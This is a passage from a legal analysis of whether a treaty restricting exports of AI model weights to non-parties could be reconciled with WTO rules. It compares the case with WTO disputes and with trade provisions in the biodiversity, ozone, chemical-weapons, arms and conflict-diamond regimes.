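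The dispute over electronic music concerned an entry in China's GATS commitments, "Sound recording distribution services". China argued that the entry covered only physical recordings, such as discs. It cited dictionaries that define a recording as an object, and said a panel should resolve any doubt in favour of the less burdensome meaning. The panel disagreed. *經貿法訊 (2010)*, a trade law newsletter from Taiwan, reports that this was one of three issues on appeal and that the Appellate Body mostly upheld the panel. The Appellate Body considered the words generic enough that their coverage could change over time. This reasoning supports reading old commitments on data processing to cover remote access to an AI model.

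### Why the public morals defence failed

China defended the import rules as part of its system for keeping harmful content out. It first had to show that it could use the GATT's general exceptions, because the promise it had broken was in its accession agreement. In making that promise, China had reserved its "right to regulate trade in a manner consistent with the WTO Agreement". The Appellate Body held that this right includes relying on an exception, as long as the measure is clearly linked to the regulation of trade in the goods concerned.

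The defence then failed the necessity test. The panel accepted that public morals were highly important and assumed that the prohibited content could harm them, but China could not show why only state-owned companies could check for such content. China argued that private companies should not have to pay for a public task, but it gave almost no evidence of the cost. It also suggested that companies with foreign investors might not understand Chinese values. The Appellate Body answered that the same people could review the same books regardless of who owned the company.

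China also argued that its state plan kept the number of importers small enough to supervise. When the panel asked for the plan, China said it was not written down. The panel still provisionally accepted that the plan could help protect public morals, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding for lack of evidence. The United States had also proposed that the Chinese government review all imports itself instead. The government already made the final decision on films and DVDs and could charge fees for the work, and China did not prove that reviewing books and newspapers too would be an undue burden.

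In *Trading Cultures*, Conconi and Pauwelyn (2011) expected the ruling to have little effect on trade volume, because China could still block any work it found objectionable. But they thought foreign producers might earn much more by importing and distributing their own works.

The reasoning about ownership is a problem for the example clause, which excludes buyers because their country has not joined the treaty. A would need evidence that something about non-parties, such as a lack of inspections, makes the weights less safe there, and would repeat China's mistake if it merely suspected that foreigners would be careless.

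### The use that the WTO made of the convention

China cited UNESCO's convention and a non-binding 2001 UNESCO declaration to show that cultural goods carry values and identity and so differ from ordinary goods. It did not claim that the convention overrode WTO law. The United States responded by citing Article 20(2) of the convention, which leaves rights and duties under other treaties unchanged. Australia supported the American argument, according to the trade law centre at NCCU, a university in Taiwan. Korea added that WTO panels may not add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. Australia also distinguished cultural value from morality, arguing that the cultural value of books in Australia would not entitle its government to control all book imports in the name of public morals.

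The panel accepted that cultural imports can affect public morals, then examined the kinds of content that China prohibited. On appeal, China asked the Appellate Body to be "mindful" of the special nature of cultural goods. The Appellate Body's report records that request among China's arguments, but its analysis of the public morals defence does not mention the convention. The convention therefore supported only the part of China's case that was easiest to win. The reservation in China's accession agreement, which is part of WTO law, helped China more because it let China invoke the exceptions.

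Neither body decided what Article 20 means, or whether a state could use the convention as a full defence. Whatever Article 20 provided, China would have had trouble with such a defence because the United States was not a party to the convention, which put China in the same position towards it as A is towards C. A case between two parties to the convention would test Article 20 better, but no WTO ruling in such a case appears to have tested it.

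### Exemptions inside trade agreements

Canada has protected its cultural industries more directly by excluding them from trade agreements. It obtained the first such exemption in its 1988 agreement with the United States, and both NAFTA and the USMCA kept a version of it. Under Article 32.6 of the USMCA, almost none of the agreement applies to Canadian measures on cultural industries, which include publishing, film, music and broadcasting. Canada doesn't have to prove that such a measure is necessary or that no milder one would work. The European Union usually seeks a narrower exclusion that covers only audiovisual services.

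In return, Canada accepted a right for the United States to retaliate. If a cultural measure would have broken the agreement without the exemption, the United States may respond with a measure of "equivalent commercial effect". It may do so without first winning a case, and it may target an industry unrelated to culture. The threat alone can be effective. In 1995 the United States threatened sanctions after Canada's broadcasting regulator removed an American country music channel from cable television. The dispute ended with a deal that gave the American channel a share in its Canadian rival.

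An exemption applies only to claims under the agreement that contains it. Although NAFTA's cultural exemption was already in force, the United States challenged Canada's magazine rules at the WTO, where Canada had no such exemption. A USMCA exemption for AI weights would likewise leave C free to bring its GATT complaint.

A right of retaliation might make an AI exemption easier for C to accept. A could keep its ban, and C could raise tariffs at once instead of waiting years for a ruling that A might block by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. But C would still have to put a value on its loss, and a small country would still have little leverage.

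### Article 20 in an AI treaty

Copying Article 20 into the AI treaty would leave A worse off than a simple yielding clause. If A's firm again wanted to sell weights to the buyer in C, A's GATT duty to C would be unchanged under the second paragraph. But under the first paragraph the AI treaty would not be subordinate, so B could insist that A enforce the ban. A would have to perform both treaties in good faith, which is impossible if no GATT exception applies. The cultural convention largely avoids this problem because, unlike the example clause, it seldom requires a restriction on trade.

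The comparison has limits, because the convention mostly protects home markets from imports, while an AI treaty would hold back exports. A government that limits foreign films regulates what its own public sees, but A would be controlling what people in C may possess, which is harder to present as a domestic matter. A film quota mainly costs foreign studios sales, whereas the ban on weights costs A's own developer a sale and may leave the buyer in C with no equivalent product. This makes A's motive look less protectionist, but C's loss may be greater.

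The convention also does not require its parties to treat non-parties worse. France can apply the same quota to American films as to those of any other country outside Europe, without having to defend a distinction between parties and non-parties. The ban on sales in the example clause, however, depends on that distinction.

Finally, a country can keep pursuing its cultural policy after losing a trade case. If China has to let private companies import books, it can still inspect them, and it can change its rules again later. But if A complied with a WTO ruling by licensing the sale of a covered model, the buyer in C would keep a copy of the weights even if A later won the right to restore the ban.

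## What the biodiversity treaties show

The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, contains a clause that overrides other treaties in cases of serious harm. Governments rejected a clause of that kind in the first draft of UNESCO's cultural convention. Nearly every state except the United States has joined the biodiversity convention, which aims to conserve species and ecosystems and to share the benefits of genetic resources, meaning plants, animals and microbes that are useful for their genes. Two later agreements under it, the Cartagena and Nagoya protocols, cover trade in genetically modified organisms and access to genetic resources. Their parties have also had to work out how to control data that anyone can copy, which is the main difficulty with model weights.

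### An exception for serious harm

Article 22 of the Convention on Biological Diversity preserves parties' rights and duties under "any existing international agreement", except where exercising them "would cause a serious damage or threat to biological diversity". The AI treaty could include a similar exception for a serious threat of catastrophe from AI. Its effect on state A would depend on whether the model in question posed such a threat.

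Suppose the firm wants to sell C the weights of a weather-forecasting model that exceeds 10^26 operations. The sale threatens nobody, so the AI treaty would not affect A's GATT duties and A could allow the sale. If tests showed that the model could help a small group make a pathogen, the exception would apply and A would have to stop the sale. A would then need a defence under the GATT, but its health defence is strongest for such models. The exception would therefore confine most of the conflict between the treaties to cases that A has a fair chance of winning.

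Article 22 does not specify who decides whether a threat is serious, so each party at first judges for itself. If two parties disagree, the convention provides for negotiation and mediation, and for a binding decision only if both have agreed to accept one. No tribunal appears to have used the exception to set aside a trade right. This arrangement would work badly for an AI treaty, because a government whose own company stood to profit from a sale would be tempted to find the model harmless. The treaty body could decide instead, but a WTO panel would treat its finding only as evidence.

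The evidence would also be harder to gather. Ecologists can count a species before and after people start to trade in it, but nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past ones. Inspectors would have to rely on tests of what the model can do and on their judgement of who might misuse it. Article 22 helps a little because the sale only has to cause a "threat", so nobody has to show that a disaster would follow. The convention's preamble adds that where there is a threat of significant biodiversity loss, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action.

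Like any conditional clause, the exception would bind only parties, so C, as a non-party, could still bring its GATT complaint even if A proved the threat. The clause also preserves rights only under "existing" agreements. Governments concluded the convention in 1992, two years before the WTO agreements, so lawyers can argue about whether the clause preserves WTO rights at all. The same wording in an AI treaty would preserve rights under today's WTO rules, but not necessarily under the next trade agreement A signed.

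### Recitals that point in different directions

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* covers "living modified organisms", such as seeds whose genes scientists have altered. More than 130 governments adopted it in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003. The main exporters of modified crops, including the United States and Canada, wanted a clause that preserved their WTO rights, and the European Union opposed one. They compromised on three recitals in the preamble:

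- trade and environment agreements "should be mutually supportive";
- nobody should interpret the protocol as changing a party's rights and duties under existing agreements;
- the recital on existing agreements is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol" to them.

UNESCO's negotiators used much the same formula five years later, but they put it in an article rather than a preamble. A preamble creates no duties and only helps to interpret the articles. An exporting country could rely on the recital about existing rights and an importing country on the one about subordination, so a tribunal would have to decide the dispute on other grounds.

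Article 4 of the Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010, covers the protocol's relationship with other treaties. It repeats the convention's exception for serious harm and adds that this is not intended to create a hierarchy between treaties. If some parties conclude a separate treaty on sharing a particular kind of genetic resource, and that treaty is consistent with the protocol's aims, the separate treaty governs that resource between them. An AI treaty could similarly defer to a later agreement on, for example, models that design pathogens. Such a clause would not resolve the conflict with the GATT, which is a general trade agreement rather than a specialised one.

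### Consent before import

Under the Cartagena Protocol's main procedure, the importing country decides whether to accept a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed. The exporting side must notify the importing country's government before the first shipment. That government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment, and its silence does not count as consent. Article 10(6) lets it refuse even if scientists are uncertain how much harm the organism might do. Crops meant for eating or processing go through a lighter procedure, in which governments post their decisions in a shared database.

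Requiring the importing country's consent protects a country that does not want the product, but C wants the weights. If the AI treaty required only C's consent, C would give it and the sale would go ahead. But C cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere whom a buyer in C might harm.

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health, also requires governments to base import restrictions on a risk assessment. A government that assesses the risk properly can therefore often comply with both treaties, which helps explain why Rivera-Torres (2003), in *The Biosafety Protocol and the WTO*, found few likely conflicts between them. The treaties differ mainly on precaution. Under the SPS Agreement, a government that lacks sufficient evidence may restrict a product only provisionally, and it must seek more evidence and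 review the restriction within a reasonable time. Article 10(6) of the protocol sets no such limit.

The SPS Agreement would not govern the example clause, because it concerns risks such as pests, diseases and toxins. A could still cite the Appellate Body's remark in a 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef, quoted in a later WTO panel report, that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" where damage to health may be irreversible. But the Appellate Body also held that precaution does not excuse a measure that otherwise breaks the agreement. A would therefore still need its tests, though it could use the remark to argue that they were sufficient evidence.

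### Trade with non-parties

Article 24 of the Cartagena Protocol allows trade with non-parties as long as it is "consistent with the objective of this Protocol". Parties may make agreements with non-parties about that trade, and must encourage non-parties to join the Protocol. Mexico, a party, can buy modified seed from the United States, a non-party, after assessing the risk as it would for seed from another party.

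Article 24 is almost the reverse of the example clause, which bars every sale to a non-party, however safe. Under a similar rule, A could license a sale to C if C adopted equal safeguards, and C would lose its best argument under the GATT's general exceptions. But C would get much of the treaty's benefit without joining. The phrase "consistent with the objective" is also vague, so parties might set very different conditions. If A accepted one non-party's safeguards but refused another's that were just as good, it would be discriminating again.

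### The biotech dispute

In October 1998 the European Communities, as the European Union was then known at the WTO, stopped approving genetically modified products, although no law required this. According to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), five member states, the European Commission or both held up the applications. Some member states also banned products that the Communities had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003.

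The panel ruled against the European Communities in September 2006. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel found the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals, contrary to the SPS Agreement. The national bans failed because the governments had not based them on risk assessments. Those governments could not claim that the evidence was insufficient either, since the Communities' own scientific committees had already evaluated the products. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe.

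The European Communities argued that the panel should interpret the SPS Agreement in the light of the biodiversity convention and the Cartagena Protocol. They relied on the Vienna Convention's rule about other law that applies between "the parties". According to a news account reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network critical of the WTO, the panel took "the parties" to mean all WTO members. The United States had not ratified the biodiversity convention, and none of the three complainants had joined the protocol, so the panel had no duty to consider either treaty. The panel did not decide what would happen if everyone in the dispute had joined a treaty but some other WTO members had not. A and B would be in that position if B challenged a refused licence.

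The panel did accept that it could use another treaty much as it would use a dictionary, as evidence of a word's ordinary meaning, even if the disputing states had not joined that treaty. In the first shrimp case, for example, the Appellate Body had cited environmental treaties to show that "exhaustible natural resources" include living things. When the biotech panel asked the European Communities which provisions it should consider, they listed several without explaining how these related to the WTO rules, and the panel relied on none of them. A would have to explain the connection, which it could do by tying a definition or technical standard in the AI treaty to a particular word in the GATT. It could make this argument even against C.

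Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth Europe and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy protested that the ruling undermined the protocol and precaution, according to Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*. Lawyers objected more to the panel's membership test. A study group of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, noted in 2006 that large treaties hardly ever have exactly the same members. On the panel's reading, WTO law would therefore become more isolated from other treaties as more states joined the WTO. A blog post, *WTO and MEAs* (2007), found the ruling ambivalent. The panel had accepted that, where another treaty did apply, it should prefer the interpretation that fit that treaty better. The writer suspected that the panel was glad not to have to apply that principle.

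The panel adopted its test out of a reasonable concern for uniform WTO rules, which the Appellate Body later shared in the case between Peru and Guatemala. But the result is extreme, because an AI treaty with 165 of the 166 WTO members would count for no more than a treaty between two of them. In a 2011 ruling on subsidies for Airbus, the Appellate Body was less strict and called for "a delicate balance" between a member's other obligations and a consistent interpretation for all members. Nobody appealed the biotech ruling, so the Appellate Body never reviewed it directly.

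### Patents and the origin of genetic resources

Article 16(5) of the biodiversity convention recognises that patents and other intellectual property rights may affect the convention, and requires parties to cooperate, "subject to national legislation and international law", so that these rights support its aims. That qualification leaves obligations under other treaties, including TRIPS, intact. If an AI treaty copied this article, A and B would have a reason to seek better rules together, but the article would not let A take a foreign developer's trade secrets.

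Developing countries complained that companies were patenting inventions based on their plants and traditional knowledge without permission or payment, and asked that patent applicants disclose where the material came from. TRIPS requires applicants to explain how an invention works, but not where its ingredients originated. In 2006, Brazil, India and several other WTO members proposed amending TRIPS to require them to disclose the origin as well. The United States and Japan preferred to leave the matter to contracts between providers and users of the material, and WTO members never agreed on the amendment.

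They made more progress at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. HFG's *WIPO adopts Historic Treaty on Intellectual Property* traces the talks to a Colombian proposal of 1999. According to IISD, negotiations began in 2001 and ended with a treaty in May 2024. Under the treaty, a patent applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource must disclose the resource's country of origin, or its source if the origin is unknown. The penalties are mild because a country may not cancel a patent just because the applicant failed to disclose this, unless there was fraud.

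The treaty needs 15 parties to take effect, according to WIPO (2024). By the summer of 2026, only Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had joined, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*. After a quarter of a century, governments have agreed to require one extra piece of information in patent applications, and that requirement is not yet in force. An AI treaty could similarly require applicants to declare whether they had used a covered model. That would probably be compatible with TRIPS, but it would not bind developers who keep their weights secret and never apply for a patent.

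### Genetic data that anyone can copy

Model weights most closely resemble what the biodiversity treaties call digital sequence information, which is mainly the order of the chemical units in an organism's DNA, recorded as text and stored in databases. A company that wanted to study a plant's genes once had to obtain the plant, but now it can often download the sequence. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, requires permission to collect the physical sample. It does not clearly cover the data once they are online, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). An AI treaty that controlled only physical drives containing weights would leave the same gap for weights shared online.

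By the time governments took up the issue of genetic sequence data in 2016, the data had already spread widely. The three main databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, are linked and free to use. They record 34 million downloads a year, and only 16% of their sequences include a country of origin. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that companies should share the benefits of using such data, and in 2024 they created the Cali Fund to collect the money.

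The Cali Fund asks large companies in industries that depend on genetic data, such as drugs and cosmetics, for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, instead of trying to trace who used which sequence. Payment is voluntary, and Climate Action Network's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* blamed rich countries for blocking mandatory contributions. The drug industry objects that the fund overlaps with existing rules and that not every medicine relies on such data, according to UA.News' *Fundusz Cali otrzymał 7 085 dolarów przy celu 1 mld dolarów*, which summarises a Guardian report.

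The fund was meant to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 in total, from five small companies. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that the parties reaffirmed the suggested rates at their conference in Yerevan, Armenia, that autumn, but postponed several rules to the next conference, in 2028. Payments to the fund are voluntary, so they don't restrict trade or conflict with WTO law.

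In a parallel dispute over pathogens, some governments want to control the data before anyone publishes them. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left its rules on sharing pathogen data to a later annex. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), wealthy countries favour a database that scientists everywhere can easily use. Some poorer countries want to limit access to users who register and sign contracts with the WHO. The contracts might require users to supply a share of any resulting vaccine or drug at reduced cost. Both sides cite Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly, but rich countries then bought most of the early doses. An eighth round of talks in September 2026 achieved little.

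A closed database resembles remote access to an AI model because its operator can check each user and set conditions, while an open database is more like publishing the weights. However, remote access gives the developer more control than a closed database gives its operator, because a registered user of the database may still receive a copy of the data.

Governments also have a much better chance of controlling weights than sequences before release, because many laboratories can sequence the same organism but only a few developers can train a covered model. After release, the potential harm from weights is greater. A company that copied a sequence without permission can pay for it later, but no payment would undo an attack made with stolen weights. The Cali Fund's approach of collecting money instead of tracing copies would therefore be useless against misuse of weights.

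### The clause in the high seas agreement

The newest biodiversity treaty, which covers the ocean beyond national jurisdiction, took effect on 17 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026). It had 100 parties by 23 September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026), and its first conference is due in January 2027. Unlike the older treaties, it expressly covers sequence data, at least from marine organisms. It also gives each batch of samples a standard identifier so that later users can trace where the data came from. Developers could label model weights similarly, though someone who stole a copy could probably remove the label.

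Article 5 requires parties to interpret and apply the agreement in a way that "does not undermine" other relevant treaties and international bodies. This works well as a division of labour. For example, regional fisheries organisations still set catch quotas and the International Seabed Authority still regulates deep-sea mining, while parties can create protected areas under the new agreement.

An AI treaty could not divide responsibilities with the WTO so clearly, because both would apply to the same sale. If any breach of the GATT "undermines" it, Article 5's wording would make an AI treaty yield to the GATT. If the wording covers only damage to the trading system as a whole, A would remain liable to C for enforcing the ban. No court or panel appears to have interpreted Article 5, so drafters who borrowed its wording would face the same uncertainty.

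### What carries over to AI

Modified organisms and weights can both multiply after release, and nobody can reliably recall them. The Cartagena Protocol's approach of assessing a product before its first shipment is therefore a sensible template for AI. It would also help with the example clause's crude threshold, because an assessor could clear the weather-forecasting model. But the assessor would have to work for the exporting side or the treaty body, and the exporter would need permission to sell to a willing buyer.

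Developing countries' experience with genetic data will probably affect what they ask of an AI treaty. They have seen a voluntary fund collect about ten thousand dollars, and in the pandemic talks they want guarantees in a contract before they share anything. A country in C's position might well ask for guaranteed remote access to the best models in return for giving up the weights. The example clause does not restrict remote access, but it does not guarantee it either. A government can cut off that access quickly, as the letters to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

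The biodiversity treaties are least useful as a guide to how a treaty can work without a major power. The United States is not a party to the convention, either protocol or the high seas agreement, yet a party to the Cartagena Protocol can still refuse American seed, because a country can block imports without anyone else's help. An export ban works only if every country that can supply the product takes part. A single non-party able to train covered models could sell C the weights that A had refused to export.

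## Treaties that do restrict trade, and how far AI resembles them

The Montreal Protocol (1987) phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It forbids its parties to trade in these chemicals with non-parties, because the phase-out would have achieved little if factories could move to a country that had not joined and supply members from there. Treaties on hazardous waste, chemical weapons, endangered species and conventional arms also require governments to stop certain exports, but they differ considerably in how they treat non-parties.

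### Treaties that ban trade with non-parties

*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, required parties to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties at the start of 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties at the start of 1993. Later paragraphs extend both bans to newer groups of chemicals. Parties also promise to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies for such exports. They may still help non-parties recycle, destroy or replace the chemicals.

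Article 4 differs from the example clause mainly in giving a country in C's position a way to qualify. Under paragraph 8, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and has submitted data showing this. Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C* lists a decision on applying this paragraph to Colombia. Because the parties decide together, an exporting country cannot favour friendly countries on its own, but C would still need the approval of states that want it to join.

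Paragraph 9 covers amendments by treating a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. Suppose an AI treaty copied this rule and the parties later lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations. If B rejected the change, the other parties would have to stop selling it models between the old and new thresholds. B would have a weaker complaint than C, at least under the Vienna Convention, because B accepted the rule when it joined.

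The Basel Convention (1989) protects countries, mostly poor ones, from other countries' hazardous waste. Article 4(5) forbids parties to export waste to non-parties or import it from them. But Article 11 lets a party make a separate agreement with a non-party if its terms are no less environmentally sound than the convention's. The United States, a non-party, trades waste with Canada under such an agreement. De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that without the ban, parties could evade their duties by shipping waste to non-parties. De Anzizu considers it a weakness that the convention's secretariat does not check how governments apply these rules. A similar article in an AI treaty would let a party sell weights to a non-party with good safeguards, but a lenient agreement with one non-party could be used to get around the whole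 ban.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to the example clause. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few if any peaceful uses, and each party may possess no more than one tonne of them in total, according to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* says that a party may transfer these chemicals only to another party, for a few purposes such as medical research, and that the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. The convention has no exemption for a non-party with equal safeguards.

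The convention also covers chemicals with ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. Since April 2000, the convention has banned parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties too. Exports to non-parties of Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, require only an end-use certificate from the importing government. The Schedule 2 rule is a useful precedent for A because it flatly bans selling non-parties a product that most buyers want for peaceful work.

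### Treaties that admit non-parties on conditions

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), adopted in 1973, requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants. It has three lists, with stricter rules for species in greater danger. Non-parties can take part if their authorities issue documents comparable to the convention's permits. De Anzizu says wildlife traders abused this rule by sending specimens through non-parties to make them look legal. In 1994 the parties responded by accepting documents only from non-parties that had told the secretariat about their competent authorities and scientific institutions.

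C could similarly certify that a buyer would store weights securely. But a false certificate would do more damage than a false CITES permit, which covers only the animals in the shipment. Someone who obtained weights with a false certificate could make any number of copies.

The Minamata Convention on mercury (2013) requires more of non-parties. A party may export mercury to a non-party that consents in writing and certifies that it protects health and the environment and will use the mercury only as the convention allows. TESS's *Trade-Related Considerations in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025), a briefing for negotiators of a plastics treaty, reproduces this provision. C could meet a comparable condition for weights without joining the AI treaty.

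The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional weapons, from pistols to warships, and took effect on 24 December 2014. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* records 118 parties. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting government knows that the arms would be used for genocide or certain other crimes. Article 7 requires the government to assess other risks and refuse the export if an overriding risk remains. Both articles apply whether or not the buyer's country has joined the treaty. The preamble, reproduced in ICRC's *Arms Trade Treaty*, recognises states' legitimate interest in acquiring arms and calls for "non-discriminatory" implementation.

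Article 26 of the Arms Trade Treaty protects its parties' obligations under other agreements, present or future, but only "where those obligations are consistent with this Treaty". In an AI treaty, a clause with that condition would look like a savings clause but give the AI treaty priority. A's GATT duty to let B buy weights without a discretionary licence would be inconsistent with the AI treaty, so the clause would not preserve it. C could ignore the clause because it had not joined. *Article 26* (2021), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, notes that the provision was controversial because it seemed able to undermine the Arms Trade Treaty.

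Article 26 also stops parties from citing the treaty to void defence cooperation agreements with each other. If country A had promised country B's army access to its best models, the same wording in an AI treaty would make it harder for A to withdraw that promise on safety grounds.

### What the absence of a WTO ruling proves

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on a restriction that any of these treaties required. The American ban in the shrimp case protected turtles that CITES lists, but CITES did not require the ban. TESS counts at least 15 environmental treaties with trade controls, and almost 2,000 measures that governments took to carry out such treaties and that appear in a WTO database. It states that nobody has ever found such a measure contrary to WTO rules, but not whether any government has challenged one. According to the WTO's website in January 2009, none had done so by then.

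This record shows that governments can accept such restrictions, but not that the restrictions are lawful. A WTO panel rules only when a member complains, and few members had reason to. According to de Anzizu, the Montreal Protocol was the first environmental treaty that every state ratified, so by 2009 no country remained outside it to bring a case. Of the few states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, only Egypt and Israel belong to the WTO.

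A might still argue that by tolerating these bans for decades, WTO members have agreed that the GATT's exceptions cover them. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, a tribunal takes account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a treaty means. But silence is weak evidence of agreement, and members have openly left the question unsettled. In 2001 they agreed to negotiate on how WTO rules relate to environmental treaties, but the talks never produced an agreement. The mandate, reproduced in the WTO's *Compilation of Submissions under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Declaration* (2003), limited the talks to relations "among parties" to the treaty in question. This excluded the problem of non-parties, which worried the WTO's environment committee more. Ecologic's *Trade and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* observes that the two bodies of rules seem not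 to conflict in practice, but that their relationship remains unclear.

A legal analysis on the website of the Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO) goes further and argues that the WTO's dispute body has no basis for jurisdiction over an environmental treaty's trade provisions. This is right in the narrow sense that nobody can challenge a treaty itself at the WTO. But C would challenge the law or order A used to stop the sale, which is a measure of a WTO member. The WTO's website said that its own dispute system was the only possible forum if one side had not signed the environmental treaty.

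### The waiver for conflict diamonds

The governments that set up the Kimberley Process did not rely on the GATT's exceptions, even though their aim was to stop wars. In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and elsewhere paid for weapons by selling rough diamonds. Diamond-producing countries met in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000 to find a way to stop this trade, and the resulting scheme took effect on 1 January 2003. Each participating country certifies that its rough diamond exports contain no conflict diamonds, and refuses to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. The scheme is not a treaty, so each government carries it out through its own laws.

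The refusal to trade with non-participants raised the same difficulty as the example clause. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reported that the matter went to the WTO because of the most-favoured-nation rule. Eleven countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Sierra Leone, asked for a waiver, according to Even Zohar (2003), a writer on the diamond trade. The European Community, home to Antwerp's large diamond market, did not, perhaps because it considered the existing exceptions sufficient.

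The WTO's General Council granted the waiver on 15 May 2003 and backdated it to the start of the year. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), the waiver suspended GATT Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1. A would probably breach the same three provisions by stopping a sale of weights on a drive to C. The waiver covered only bans that were necessary to stop trade with non-participants and consistent with the scheme. Any other WTO member could use it by notifying the WTO.

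Under the Clean Diamond Trade Act, Congress allowed the law to take effect only once the president certified that a WTO waiver, or a binding UN Security Council decision to similar effect, was in force. The Act would lapse if neither was in force. The United Nations' *General Assembly Text Strongly Supports 'Kimberley Process' Certification Scheme* (2003) reported that the General Assembly backed the scheme, but the Assembly's support would not have met that condition.

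C could argue that eleven governments would hardly have asked for permission if the GATT clearly allowed bans on trade with countries outside a security scheme. A could fairly reply that the waiver stated that members granted it for legal certainty and did not prejudge whether the bans broke WTO rules. The episode therefore shows that careful governments thought the risk of losing a case was worth removing, but not that the bans were illegal. Those governments also had more sympathetic facts than A, since no WTO member wanted to defend a rebel army's diamond sales, while many would want to defend their own companies' purchases of AI models.

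Members that rely on a waiver also depend on later decisions to extend it. The first one ran only to the end of 2006, and members have extended it since. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) shows another extension request on the General Council's agenda that December.

The Kimberley Process has been slow to adapt to new kinds of conflict. It defines conflict diamonds by their link to rebel movements, so it does not cover abuses by government forces. Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, reports that a small number of participants blocked reform after three years of work. If an AI treaty required consensus to change its threshold of 10^26 operations, a few parties could keep the threshold in place long after it stopped identifying the dangerous models.

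### Supplier groups and software in the public domain

Governments also coordinate export controls through groups that have no treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, for which India had used a Canadian reactor. Its 48 members agree on guidelines for nuclear exports and apply them through national licensing. With some exceptions, a country without nuclear weapons can buy listed items only if it accepts international inspections of all its nuclear activities, but it does not have to join the group. In 2008 the members exempted India from the inspection condition, which shows that politics can override a common standard.

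The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. They agree by consensus on lists of items to control. Each government then decides whether to license a sale, and other members cannot veto its decision.

Neither group's guidelines are legally binding, so a member cannot claim that they prevail over the GATT where the two conflict. It must defend its own licensing decisions under the WTO's exceptions. The 1988 ruling on Japanese chips also showed that a government cannot avoid Article XI:1 by acting informally. A member can invoke the security exception for fissionable materials to defend controls on nuclear exports, but many of Wassenaar's dual-use items do not fit as clearly under any of the exceptions.

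A dispute between Japan and South Korea might have clarified this. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to Korea of three materials used to make chips and screens, and defended the change as ordinary control of sensitive goods. Korea complained to the WTO under the most-favoured-nation rule and Article XI:1, among other provisions. It withdrew the case in March 2023, when relations improved, so no panel examined Japan's defence.

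The Wassenaar rule that matters most for AI exempts software and technology "in the public domain" from the controls. This covers anything made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and a copyright notice alone does not count as such a restriction. Because the exemption applies to both software and technology, it would matter little which of the two weights are. Most open-weight models would probably qualify once they are online, but a model might not if its licence forbids users to pass the weights on or allows them to do so only for certain purposes.

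It is less clear whether the exemption protects the first release, because until then the weights are not public. The same question arose in the Netherlands in 2012, when the government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing experiments on bird flu. A court agreed in 2013 that an unpublished paper was not yet in the public domain, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. China's draft controls, in line with the first court's reasoning, would require a licence for a new open release.

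The exemption does not make the example clause unlawful, because Wassenaar is not legally binding. But many governments have copied the exemption into their export laws, and would have to amend those laws before enforcing the ban on publication. The ban would also depart from the practice of the main exporting countries, which have generally not controlled information once it is public.

### Copyable files and physical goods

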